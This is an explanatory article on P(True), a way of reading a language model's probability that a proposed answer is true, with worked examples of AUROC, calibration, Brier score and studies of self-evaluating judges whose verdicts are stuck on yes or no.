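# Asking a language model whether its own answer is correct: P(True) and the tendency to always say yes or always say no

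## What does it mean to ask a model whether its own answer is correct?

P(True) is the probability that a language model gives to the word "True", or to a label standing for it, when a prompt shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, introduced it as a way to have a model evaluate its own output. Researchers have since used it as a general measure of uncertainty and to flag answers that may be made up. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns the probability into a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer is correct. Some models give a yes verdict for nearly every answer and others give a no, regardless of the quality of the answers, and the direction can change with the wording of the prompt and the way the probability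 is read.

### From next-token probabilities to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To produce an answer, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling at temperature 1. Lower temperatures shift the choice further towards the more probable tokens. When tokens are picked at random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

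P(True) uses this machinery twice. Suppose the question is who the first president of the United States was, an example that Kadavath and colleagues use. The first prompt holds the question and the word "Answer", and the model continues with "George Washington". The second prompt repeats the question, puts the sampled text after the label "Proposed Answer", offers the options (A) True and (B) False, and breaks off in the middle of a sentence that one of the two labels would complete. The model need not write anything here. The software reads the probabilities of the labels as the next token and divides one by the sum of both, the normalised form that Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, also use:

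P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If (A) has probability 0.72 and (B) has 0.08, P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other tokens and is left out of the calculation, which is one reason the choice of tokens matters.

When a model answers freely, the probability of a correct answer is split among all its phrasings, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" each get only part of it, although both are right. Kadavath and colleagues found that the model's probabilities better matched how often answers were correct when the model saw the options first and each option was a single token. The True/False question gives the model a choice of this kind, however long the answer is.

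The second prompt does not mark the proposed answer as the model's own, and a language model typically has no explicit way to tell tokens it generated from tokens someone else supplied. Self-evaluation, in which a model judges an answer it produced, therefore differs from grading someone else's answer in where the text came from, but the prompt can be identical.

The template has several variants. Kadavath and colleagues also tried listing five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept that list and put up to 20 worked examples in front, each with the correct verdict filled in. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, ask for a sentence stating that the answer is true or false,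 instead of a lettered choice, and use the probability of the token "true" as the score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asks in a fresh chat and averages over both orders of the two options, so that a preference for one letter is not mistaken for a preference for "True". *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, uses "P(True)" for a different quantity, the share of sampled programs that pass external tests, which involves no self-evaluation.

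Each answer gets a separate True/False question, so the scores of incompatible answers need not add up to 1. Matta and colleagues tested this on 1,500 factual questions with a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family. They sampled 16 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and added up the scores of the groups. On average, the total differed from 1 by 4.1. A gap that large is possible only if several incompatible answers get substantial scores, so a P(True) of 0.9 does not imply that the alternatives share the remaining 0.1.

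### Other signals of uncertainty

P(True) is one of at least five common signals, and studies often compare them under the shared name "confidence".

The confidence measure that takes the least computation is the likelihood of the answer's own tokens. If "George" has probability 0.80 and "Washington" has probability 0.95 after it, the answer has a likelihood of 0.76. The likelihood reflects how expected the exact wording is, and it shrinks as answers get longer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests a version that averages over the tokens.

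Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out, such as "80 percent". Users can ask for it in any chat window, without access to the model's probabilities. However, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that it is systematically too high, particularly in models trained to follow instructions.

Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which six of ten samples give the most common answer, for a score of 0.6. This score measures how consistent the answers are, so an error that the model repeats every time scores 1.

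P(IK), short for "I know", is estimated before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained a model, with an extra output added, to predict from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the trained model gave a probability of 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall preceded the question. Unlike P(True), which concerns a fact about the world, P(IK) is thus a prediction about the model. Later authors have blurred the distinction between trained and prompted versions. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question and read the probability of "Yes". Moon's P(IK) also uses a prompt without training.

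### How to tell whether the scores are any good

Five invented answers are enough to show the usual measures. Three of the five are correct, an accuracy of 60%.

| Question | Model's answer | Correct? | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First president of the United States? | George Washington | yes | 0.90 |
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra | yes | 0.80 |
| Chemical symbol for tungsten? | Tu | no | 0.70 |
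| Year the Suez Canal opened? | 1869 | yes | 0.60 |
| Author of *Middlemarch*? | Charlotte Brontë | no | 0.20 |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in five of them; the exception is the Suez date, at 0.60, paired with the tungsten symbol, at 0.70. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83, even though every score would then be below 0.5 and every verdict would be no.

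**Calibration** means that scores match actual frequencies, so about 70% of answers that score 0.7 should be correct. The word also refers to adjusting scores until they match. **Expected calibration error** measures the mismatch. Answers are grouped into bins by score, and the error is the average gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. With two bins divided at 0.5, the upper four answers average 0.75 and three of the four are correct, so the gap is zero. The lower bin holds one wrong answer at 0.20, so its gap is 0.20. The weighted average is 0.04.

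That figure depends on the choice of bins. With one answer per bin, the same table gives an error of 0.32. The effect is exaggerated here because the table has only five answers, but published papers also calculate calibration error in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while Matta and colleagues use twenty bins of equal width and square the gaps before averaging, so their calibration errors are not directly comparable.

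A score can also have a low calibration error and still be useless. If all five answers received 0.60, the calibration error would be zero, because 60% of them are correct, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because every answer has the same score. Matta and colleagues make this argument in general form, and add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the score. A score that is well calibrated on a whole benchmark can be badly calibrated on one topic within it.

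The **Brier score** penalizes both kinds of failure. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The scores in the table have a Brier score of 0.148, compared with 0.24 for the constant 0.60 and 0.25 for a constant 0.50. Two thirds of the total penalty comes from the tungsten answer, which was wrong but had a score of 0.70.

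**Selective prediction** means withholding answers with low scores. Removing those below 0.5 leaves four answers, three of them correct. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves two, both correct, but also withholds the correct Suez date. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and a fair comparison of two scores uses the same coverage for both.

Moon cites Chow's 1970 rule that a system should answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by how serious errors are. In the scoring scheme that Moon studies, declining to answer earns t points, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A system that is correct with probability p expects p points from answering, so answering is the better choice exactly when p is greater than t. This rule works only if the score used for p is a probability of being correct. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth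 of answers requires only that the scores rank answers well, but setting a threshold of 0.75 because errors are serious also requires the scores to be calibrated. Moon treats P(True) as a probability of being correct only after it has been recalibrated on answers whose correctness is known.

### Why people want the signal

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The wording of such answers gives readers little sign that they are wrong, and the paper argues that common tests make the problem worse by giving no credit for "I don't know", so that guessing always earns a higher score on average.

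P(True) is attractive because it needs no training and, in its basic form, takes only one extra call to the same model, with a short prompt and a single position to read. It also needs no reference answer, so it applies to questions that nobody has yet settled. If the score is usable, a system could respond to a doubtful case by looking up documents, passing the question to a larger model, using more computation or declining to answer. Chen and colleagues list the same uses for scores computed before the model answers.

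Each of these savings has a limit. The provider has to expose token probabilities, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. The brainstorming variant requires sampling several additional answers. Worked examples in the prompt need known verdicts, so Farquhar and colleagues class that version as supervised, even though the model's weights never change. Testing whether the score works on a new kind of question still requires reference answers.

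In theory, checking an answer should be easier than finding one, which is a reason to expect that models can judge their own answers. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. Under their assumptions, a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying text as valid or invalid. The result applies only loosely to P(True), because their classifier applies a cut-off to the likelihood of the text and never asks the model a question. The text it classifies is also an even mix of valid text and errors drawn uniformly at random, whereas self-evaluation has to catch errors that the model itself sampled, which tend to be ones it assigns a high likelihood.

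### Incorrect and hallucinated are different things

Developers often use P(True) to detect hallucinations, but the prompt is about whether an answer is true, which is not always the same as whether it is a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed definition of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, which are one kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues focus on "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as a drug target that changes between runs with identical instructions.

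*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, instead defines an answer as hallucinated if it conflicts with the supplied text or with the training data, whether or not it is true. In one of its examples, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where the Games were held according to the document, a model replies Paris. The reply is true, but it is a hallucination because the document does not support it. Conversely, if a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date and therefore wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

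A perfect P(True) would accept the Paris answer and reject the Tokyo one, while a hallucination detector in this sense should do the opposite. To catch the Paris answer, the model has to be given the document and asked whether it supports the answer. Agnimo and colleagues used data in which human annotators had marked passages that a supplied document didn't support, whether or not the passages were true. They observe that most earlier evaluations of uncertainty scores measured correctness or general quality instead, so a good result there is stronger evidence about catching wrong answers than about catching answers that stray from a supplied document.

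## How well does P(True) separate right answers from wrong ones?

In P(True)'s first tests, in 2022, answers that scored above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers in general, and the scores became more informative as models grew. Those tests used models without chat training, and the scores were usable as probabilities only when the prompt included worked examples from the same test. A 2026 comparison of three older chat models found that P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones at close to the chance rate on three tasks and, on average, below it on a fourth.

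### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had been trained to predict text, with no further training as assistants. The tasks were trivia questions, filling in a missing word in a passage, arithmetic, school maths word problems, and short Python programs. The models wrote out their working for the word problems, and P(True) applied to the whole solution, as it did to the whole program in the Python tasks.

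P(True) demands more of a model than ordinary multiple choice, because the model has to decide whether one answer is good enough on its own, rather than which option is best. The researchers first tested this ability on answers that people had written, replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 5 or 20 solved questions first did not remove the bias.

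Asking about one answer at a time worked better. The researchers took the correct option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question in a large collection called BIG-Bench, and asked separately whether each was true. The largest model's probabilities were a good match for how often the answers were correct, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Half of the answers were correct by design, and the model had not written the wrong ones, so the result did not show that a model could judge its own output.

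Even when scoring its own answers, the 52-billion-parameter model gave visibly higher P(True) to correct answers than to wrong ones. Keeping only answers with P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy substantially, and the gain grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that, as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

The growing gain is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because it also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. If 5% of all its answers are correct, about 17% of the accepted ones are correct, a gain of 12 percentage points. If 40% of all its answers are correct, about 73% of the accepted ones are, a gain of 33 points. The gain is larger in the second case only because the model answers more questions correctly,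 since its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in both.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using AUROC, which does not depend on the share of correct answers. Models of each size judged answers from models of every size. Larger models were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, including when they judged their own. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. A capable model's own answers are therefore harder for it to judge than a weaker model's, because its mistakes are more plausible.

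The Brier score can mislead in the opposite way. On arithmetic, maths problems and programming, the smallest models got almost everything wrong. A model that is right 2% of the time would get an excellent-looking Brier score of 0.02 by giving every answer a P(True) of zero, even though this would not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This is why the Brier scores on these tasks did not fall steadily as models grew.

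### What the good results depended on

P(True) was best calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples from the same test as the question. Each example gave a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict.

Without examples from the test, calibration was poor and typical scores were near 0.5. Even this version, which Kadavath and colleagues call zero-shot, began with six general examples, three labelled true and three labelled false. It was the first prompt they tried, and they did not tune it. On arithmetic, a cutoff of 0.5 would have accepted almost every answer, right or wrong, but the right answers still had noticeably higher scores. Adding examples from the test mostly improved calibration and did much less to help rank right answers above wrong ones. For programming and maths problems, the six general examples even seemed to select correct answers better than the 20 examples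 from the test, possibly because answers to these problems are long.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, but less on programs and maths solutions. One explanation is that short answers often repeat across samples. If the same name appears in three of five samples, the model can use that count as evidence that the name is correct, and P(True) then partly measures agreement between samples. Two correct programs seldom match word for word, so repetition gives the model less evidence about them.

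The results also come almost entirely from models without chat training. Kadavath and colleagues made one quick check on a model that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce replies that people prefer. Its probabilities were badly calibrated on three evaluations, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired them. For a choice between two options, the adjustment is

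p′ = p^(1/2.5) / (p^(1/2.5) + (1 − p)^(1/2.5))

The repair changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.71, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. It makes extreme scores milder but keeps every score on the same side of 0.5 and in the same order, so it cannot correct a wrong verdict or raise the AUROC. The check also did not cover chat-trained models judging their own answers, which is how most people would now use P(True). The paper warns that its methods may work less well on such models.

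### Semantic entropy, the main rival

Another way to measure a model's uncertainty is to see how much its answers vary. Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of this by sampling 200 answers to each question and calculating the entropy, which is low when the model's probability is concentrated on a few texts and rises as it spreads over many. On trivia, entropy tended to be lower for questions the model got right. On programming, entropy became a worse signal as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

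Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented as a hallucination detector in 2024, counts meanings instead of wordings. It works in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, for example ten.
2. Use a second model to check which answers imply each other, and put those in one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
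4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ P log P.

If the only answers are "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", they form one group and the entropy is zero. If three groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues used P(True) as one of their baselines, which helped to make it a standard one in later work.

P(True) is computed for each answer, so two answers to the same question can score differently, while semantic entropy gives one score per question. Semantic entropy also takes more compute because it needs the extra samples and the second model.

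### A comparison of 46 methods

Agnimo and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. RAGTruth is the human-annotated set of summaries and answers based on supplied documents. PreciseWikiQA contains short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. LongWiki contains questions that need long factual answers, which software splits into claims and checks against Wikipedia. NonExistentRefusal contains questions about invented things, and the right response is to reject the premise.

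The table gives AUROCs averaged over three models. "Answer length" treats longer answers as more doubtful. The ranks are ranges because several methods have the same average after rounding.

| Task | What counts as an error | P(True) | Rank of P(True) | Semantic entropy | Answer likelihood | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Any passage the document does not support | 0.51 | 8–11 of 46 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
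| PreciseWikiQA | A wrong short answer | 0.50 | 40–43 of 46 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| LongWiki | Too few supported claims, or too small a share | 0.47 | 40–42 of 45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| NonExistentRefusal | Accepting that the invented thing exists | 0.42 | 34–36 of 45 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

PreciseWikiQA is the most similar of the four datasets to the 2022 trivia questions. On it, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while the likelihood of the answer's own tokens scored 0.71. P(True) ranked fairly well on RAGTruth only because most of the other methods did worse than chance.

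Withholding the answers with the lowest P(True) was also little or no better than withholding answers at random. Agnimo and colleagues measure this with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 1 if a method withholds the worst answers first and 0 if it does no better than chance. P(True) scored 0.06 on RAGTruth and slightly below 0 on the other three tasks.

Some of these averages combine very different results from different models. On RAGTruth, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.63 with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but 0.43 with the 7-billion one. On NonExistentRefusal, the values were 0.61 for the larger Llama, 0.39 for the smaller and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. An AUROC of 0.26 means that Mistral usually gave higher scores to answers that accepted the invented thing than to answers that rejected it. Reversing the scores would raise Mistral's AUROC to 0.74 but lower the larger Llama's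 to 0.39. A user would need labelled answers for each model to find out whether higher scores go with right or wrong answers.

Two of the tasks also fit the True/False question poorly. On NonExistentRefusal, a correct response may be that the model has never heard of the thing, and it is unclear whether that counts as a "true" answer. On LongWiki, the average share of supported claims was between 27% and 42%, depending on the model. A strict judge would call almost every such text false, but the task is to tell better texts from worse ones.

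The version of P(True) in this study asked only whether the proposed answer was true or false, without the worked examples that the 2022 models were given. Their absence is unlikely to explain the AUROCs, since worked examples mainly improved calibration in 2022. Agnimo and colleagues also tried showing ten sampled answers before asking the question, on RAGTruth and PreciseWikiQA, and the average AUROC stayed at about 0.50 on both.

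The scores came from the software library LM-Polygraph, and a possible fault in how it reads P(True) may have lowered them. Another method provides a partial check because it doesn't use token probabilities. The model writes its verdict ten times, and the score is the share of replies that contain "True". Averaged over the three models, this method's AUROC was about 0.57 on RAGTruth, 0.50 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.49 on LongWiki and 0.45 on NonExistentRefusal. A faulty reading of probabilities therefore cannot fully explain the poor results, although ten replies give a coarser score than a probability does.

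The age of the models is a more serious limit, since Llama 2 and this version of Mistral 7B both date from 2023. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because RAGTruth has human annotations for their answers, and kept them for the other tasks. The models also did very badly on PreciseWikiQA, getting 86% to 93% of the counted answers wrong. The 2022 results suggest that larger and more capable models judge answers better, so these figures should not be taken as representative of models in late 2026. They do show that a chat model's P(True) sometimes carries no usable information, so anyone who adopts the method has to check for this.

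No other score worked everywhere. The study compared the rankings of the methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between tasks, with the same model, tau averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, so a method's success on trivia is a poor predictor of its success on summaries. The labels seem to be less of a problem. A language model judged the answers on three of the tasks, and replacing it with another barely changed the ranking of the methods.

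### Thresholds that do not carry over

Even when the AUROC is good, the user still has to choose a cut-off. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tested how well cut-offs chosen on one set of questions work on another, using 19 methods and two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Its version of P(True) shows the model several sampled answers.

The researchers chose a target, such as catching 80% of the wrong answers, and used 500 questions with known answers to find the cut-off that met it. They then applied the cut-off to 1,000 trivia questions and measured how far the result was from the target. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, across every target from 0 to 100%.

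| Questions used to set the cut-off | P(True), Llama | Semantic entropy, Llama | P(True), GPT | Semantic entropy, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions from the same trivia set | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 6.0 |
| Questions from another factual test | 8.7 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 2.9 |
| School maths problems | 25.5 | 7.3 | 20.0 | 4.5 |

With Llama, P(True) was as dependable as semantic entropy when the cut-off was chosen and used on the same kind of question. A cut-off chosen on maths problems missed the target share of wrong answers caught by an average of 25 percentage points. An operator who used it to catch 80% of wrong trivia answers might catch little more than half, or catch nearly all of them but also reject many correct answers.

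GPT-4o-mini's P(True) missed the target catch rate by 12 points even when the cut-off came from the same trivia set, the worst result of any method tested on that model in this setting. Many tied scores would produce a miss like this. If half of all wrong answers score exactly 1, a cut-off can catch either all of them or at most half, so it can't catch 60%. The study does not report whether this happened.

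It also tested the methods on inputs less tidy than benchmark questions. Typing errors and earlier conversation turns did little harm to most methods. An instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation did more harm, even though it left the questions and their correct answers unchanged. Methods that compare several sampled answers were less affected than the rest. An operator who adds such an instruction to make a chatbot sound assured may therefore weaken the signals meant to show when it is wrong.

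For long answers, the researchers split the text into claims and scored each one. Asking about a claim in the context of the original question worked worst. Writing a new question that the claim would answer worked better, and having the model answer that new question afresh, then checking whether it reached the same claim, worked best. All three methods were less reliable than scoring short answers, and each extra question takes more compute.

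Combining scores helped more. On trivia with GPT-4o-mini, the best single method had a prediction–rejection ratio of 0.77. Averaging all 19 methods, after using 100 questions to put their scores on a common scale, raised it to 0.83. A mediocre score can therefore still be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the others, though these results don't show how much P(True) contributed.

### How much of the score is about the question?

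A high AUROC may show only that a model can recognise hard questions, not that it can recognise its own mistakes. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 easy questions correctly but only 10 of 100 hard ones. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard question 0.1, without looking at the answers, would give an AUROC of 0.90.

The 100 correct and 100 wrong answers form 10,000 pairs. In 8,100 of them, the correct answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the correct answer scores higher. Another 1,800 pairs are ties, which count as half, and in the remaining 100 the wrong answer scores higher. The AUROC is therefore (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are correct. Yet if the model gave two different answers to the same question, they would get the same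 score, so the score couldn't be used to tell which was right.

A score can do much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones without depending on the particular answer given. Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same value, yet it had an AUROC of 0.68 on PreciseWikiQA. Kadavath and colleagues report a higher AUROC, 0.864, on new trivia questions for the trained version of P(IK), which uses only the question.

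"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" notes that its P(IK) scores might reflect how hard questions are in general instead of what the model itself knows. The paper tests this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which have the same design but different training text. It looks at the trivia questions that only one of them got right (650 for A and 826 for B).

| Trivia questions | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
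|---|---|---|
| Right for A, wrong for B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Right for B, wrong for A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the set of questions it had answered correctly. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have rated the two sets in the same order, so it also contains some information about the particular model. The gaps are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points, but the test may understate how much of this information P(IK) contains. Questions on which two similar models disagree are probably borderline for both, which would narrow the gaps.

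In a further test, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. For A's successes, the predictor built from A had an AUROC of 0.8633 and the one built from B had 0.8631. For B's successes, the predictor built from B had 0.8717 and the one built from A had 0.8460. A model therefore had at most a small advantage in predicting its own successes, and another model trained on its record could achieve most of P(IK)'s accuracy on trivia.

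P(IK) depends on the contents of the prompt as well as the question's difficulty. For school maths problems, it rose as the prompt included more of a correct solution and fell when the prompt contained a solution to a different problem. Solutions that led to a wrong result also raised it, but less than correct ones did.

P(IK) often did poorly on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. After training only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.606 on missing-word questions, and almost all its scores there were too low. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving a score of 0.5. Adding missing-word, arithmetic and programming questions to the training raised the AUROC on missing-word questions to 0.853.

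These experiments concern P(IK). The objection applies less to P(True), because the model sees the answer when it gives that score. But the AUROCs for P(True) in both the 2022 and the 2026 study pool answers to different questions, so they don't measure how much of the ranking depends on the answer rather than on the difficulty of the question. A stricter test would sample several answers to each question, keep the questions with both right and wrong answers, and compare scores only within each question, so that difficulty is the same for the answers being compared.

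The 2022 experiments give one hint about whether a model has privileged knowledge of its own errors. When models of different sizes judged each other's answers, the larger ones were better judges, even of answers that a smaller model had written. If models had privileged knowledge, the smaller model might have been expected to judge its own answers better than the larger one did, but general ability mattered more.

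Features of an answer unrelated to its truth can also raise an AUROC. Santilli and colleagues (2025), cited by Agnimo and colleagues, found that length can influence both an uncertainty score and the automatic grading it is tested against, so counting words may rival more elaborate methods. In Agnimo and colleagues' own data, 27% of the shortest fifth of the larger Llama's answers on RAGTruth contained unsupported passages, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 there, while P(True) had 0.63, its best result in the study. That 0.63 may partly come from P(True) giving long answers lower scores.

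A system that uses P(True) only to decide when to look something up can work well if the score is lower for hard questions, provided the score has been tested on similar kinds of question. A system that generates ten answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest P(True) needs the score to separate right answers from wrong ones among those ten, and a high AUROC across different questions is no evidence that it can.

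## What does it look like when the verdict is stuck, and how is it measured?

A model's verdict is stuck when it gives the same reply to nearly every answer, correct or not. The most visible sign is that the yes-rate, the share of judged answers that receive a yes, is close to 100% or 0%. But a high yes-rate can also be right if most of the answers are correct. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models solve maths problems and then judge their own solutions. Gemma 3 12B got 94% of the school-level problems right, so a perfect judge would have accepted 94% of its solutions. A judge that accepted every solution without checking would also have been right 94% of the time.

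### Three judges of the same 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A judge that says yes to every answer is 70% accurate, but it rejects none of the 30 wrong answers, so filtering with it leaves the same 100 answers, 70% of them correct. A judge that says no to every answer is 30% accurate and leaves no answers to use.

A third judge gives the correct answers scores from 0.95 to 0.99 and the wrong ones scores from 0.90 to 0.94. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it accepts everything, so its verdicts match those of the always-yes judge. Its AUROC is 1 because every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and a threshold of 0.945 would make all 100 verdicts right. If the always-yes judge gives every answer a score of 0.95, its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

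The same verdicts can therefore come from a good ranking with a misplaced threshold, from a score that carries no information about correctness, or from a score that the software reads at the wrong position, such as one where the model is not about to give its verdict. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines this last fault in a published P(True)-style method.

Calibration error doesn't reveal which fault is present. It would be zero for an uninformative judge that scored every answer 0.70, but it is about 0.25 for the third judge, which ranks perfectly.

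### The same faults in real models

Gulati and Wunder's data include a clear case where a judge's probabilities rank answers usefully but its yes-or-no threshold is poor. They compared each judge's probability of "YES" with its yes-or-no verdict. The verdict's AUROC, with ties counting as half, equals its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate (the share of correct answers accepted) and the true negative rate (the share of wrong answers rejected). It is 0.5 for a judge that always says yes or always says no.

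| Model judging its own solutions | Problems | AUROC of the verdict | AUROC of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | School maths | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | School maths | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Competition maths | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Competition maths | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition maths | 0.522 | 0.696 |

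On school maths, Qwen's verdicts were little better than guessing, but its probabilities ranked the solutions well. A person who reviewed only the lowest-scoring 5% would have found 31% of the errors, compared with 5% for a random selection of the same size. Of the 1,319 scores, 1,260 were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1, so rounding them to two decimals would have erased many of the small differences that the ranking depends on.

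A misplaced threshold can also show up as contradictory verdicts. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, on lists of candidate answers to arithmetic problems. Correct candidates generally scored higher than wrong ones, but many wrong ones scored above 0.5. On 55 of 200 lists, Jev accepted more than one candidate.

A model's verdict can also be stuck when its confidence ratings rank the items poorly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. With each of five prompts, every model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. Depending on the prompt, the AUROC of the confidence ratings was between 0.69 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6, but between 0.20 and 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. A general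 leaning towards "human" affects all messages alike and can't push the AUROC below 0.5, so GPT-5.4-mini's ratings must have ordered the messages backwards.

Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, found little information in the stated confidence of 13 models on four benchmarks. Each model wrote two solutions, chose the better one and gave its confidence in the choice. Three other models supplied the reference verdict by majority vote. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for choices that matched the reference. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, average confidence was higher for choices that did not match. These reversals are stronger evidence against a useful ranking than the small gap is, because scores that are close together can still rank the choices perfectly.

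### Rates, bias and floor

Either acceptance rate can look excellent on its own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark on which models check the steps of maths solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled steps "Correct" so often that its true positive rate (the share of correct steps it accepted) was high whichever model had written them. That shows skill only if the true negative rate (the share of incorrect steps it rejected) is also high.

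Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, combine the two rates into two measures. **Bias** is the accuracy on questions whose correct reply is yes minus the accuracy on questions whose correct reply is no. The **floor** is the lower of the two accuracies. When the task is to judge answers, these accuracies are the true positive and true negative rates.

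The table applies these measures to the three judges, and to a fourth that accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Judge | Yes-rate | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | Bias | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0% | +1 | 0 |
| Always no | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% | −1 | 0 |
| Perfect order, all scores above 0.90 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0% | +1 | 0 |
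| Accepts 95% of correct, 60% of wrong | 84.5% | 78.5% | 95% | 40% | +0.55 | 0.40 |

All these figures come from verdicts, so the first and third rows are identical. Only the scores behind the verdicts can distinguish those two judges.

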